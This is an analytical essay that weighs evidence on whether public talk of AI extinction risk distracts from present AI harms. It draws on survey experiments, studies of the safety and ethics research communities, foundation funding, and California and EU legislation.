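In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. Bostrom published the paperclip example twelve years before OpenAI was founded, which counts against Ball's claim if he means that the industry invented the story. Companies could still exploit a story they didn't write. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question each step of this argument, which requires that talk of extinction cause extra hype and investment and that these then distract people from present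 harm. They offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people worry about extinction.

The industry's political spending doesn't fit the charge well either. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October, rival funds that back AI safety had become a major force in the midterm elections. If warnings of catastrophe reliably weakened the case for regulation, the industry's donors would have had little reason to worry about these rivals.

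Price answers *Nature* by arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Using commercial aviation as a guide, Price suggests that the risk to the whole species should be no higher than about one in 10 million. On that view, taking some attention from present harm would be justified, and to call this a "distraction" is to assume that it wouldn't be. But Price's argument doesn't show whether talk of extinction takes any attention away, and the answer may differ for public concern, research and law.

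### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

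One group of participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change that large if the headlines had no effect,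 corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
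| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven ratings for immediate harm also rose, though mostly by too little to rule out chance. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

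The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study, whose P-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study was larger and didn't replicate the drop. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect there was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out a drop in Britain.

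The main problem with these experiments, which a bigger sample wouldn't solve, is that Hoes and Gilardi had to ask about immediate harms to measure concern about them, and asking brought those harms to mind. A distraction usually works by stopping a subject from coming up. Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas newspapers have limited space and must choose what to cover. The first two studies included a ranking task, but Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings.

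In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The study also can't show how newsrooms choose their stories, because the researchers chose the headlines. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for coverage of AI. Depending on which stories it funds, this could change what millions of people read without changing how they would react to a given headline.

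### Where the researchers and the money go

Two studies have measured how separate the safety and ethics communities are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community.

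Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the safety and ethics communities fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of that dependence on a few people would appear in this network however one divided the authors. And 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

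Co-authorship is weak evidence of whether people read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined this more directly, using 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on safety. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked 272 of the scores themselves. They found that 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

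Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4 per cent of the papers in a category they call "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description is too strong for many of these papers. A paper on mislabelled training data, for example, may leave out racial bias because it is about something else. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety.

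These studies show that the two fields are separate, but not that safety has taken researchers from ethics. That would mean people had switched fields, or newcomers had chosen safety when they would otherwise have chosen ethics, and neither study followed anyone's career. The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers at the 12 conferences suggest that safety hasn't crowded ethics out of academic publishing.

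Some funding figures also suggest that talk of catastrophe has not drawn money away from work on present harms. Warnings of extinction were widely publicised in the spring of 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the League had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and nobody knows what they would have given if the warnings had received less publicity.

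Work on catastrophe can draw on much larger sums. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. The grant comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism. It is about 27 times the size of Ford's grant to the Algorithmic Justice League. The gap doesn't show that work on catastrophe took money from work on present harm, since donors who give because they fear extinction might never have paid for audits of hiring software.

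O'Sullivan's worry about closeness to the industry has better support. According to Stan, the next wave of this funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. Researchers who warn about those companies would then rely on donations that grow with the companies' value.

### California's two kinds of law

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They cite critics who say that bills about catastrophe have steered American debate towards speculative threats. Their main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known statement on extinction, helped draft it.

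California is a useful test case because its legislators have tried to regulate both catastrophe and everyday harm. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, objecting that it judged models by their size rather than the risks of their uses. By his office's count, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the same 30 days, including bills against sexual deepfakes. In 2025 he signed SB 53, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later SB 243, State Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots. Between the two signings, new state rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect.

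Other rules on present harm failed. A bill against algorithmic discrimination died in the legislature in 2024, and in 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Opposition from business, which also helped to defeat SB 1047, is a likelier explanation for these failures than the time legislators spent on catastrophe. In California, bills about catastrophe accompanied rules on present harm, and nothing in the record suggests that the catastrophe bills replaced those rules.

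The European Union's timetable better supports the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, because the EU deferred its rules for high-risk systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. But officials justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the burden on business, not a greater fear of extinction.

O'Sullivan's American example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered civil rights and labour but placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models. The complaint about the strength of the rules is fair, but the order is weaker evidence of distraction, because without Congress a president can order companies to report on their models much more easily than he can create new rights for workers.

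### The opposite charge

People who fear extinction make the reverse complaint, that bias, deepfakes and chatbots take up attention and money needed to prevent extinction. The evidence for this is no better than the evidence that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. Yudkowsky wants a separate name for preventing extinction partly because of this worry.

Hoes and Gilardi's design could test the effect on public concern, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their article gives effect sizes only for the existential headlines. In the first study, those headlines raised concern about immediate harm, which suggests that one worry about AI can increase another. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes that general argument and welcomes the experiments, but complains that Hoes announced them with the phrase "sci-fi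 doom".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns about AI, argue that everyday harms may be a better way to get people involved than the threat of extinction. They say warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see themselves in the story. Concern rises, they say, when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. This counts against the idea that everyday harms use up a fixed supply of worry, but it doesn't show that someone who starts by worrying about a child's use of a chatbot will go on to support limits on superintelligence.

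In research, the funding figures suggest the opposite, and safety researchers have little reason to complain that ethics papers outnumber theirs. In law, SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, so California's concern with companion chatbots did not weaken it. In one week of October 2026, a new federal task force commissioned a report on dangers such as loss of control over models, and different officials, in eight states, sued OpenAI over harm to children.

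Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris moved away from existential risk, and it supports the shift because resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent. The summit looks like the best evidence that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm, but the American side did not turn to everyday harms instead. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.
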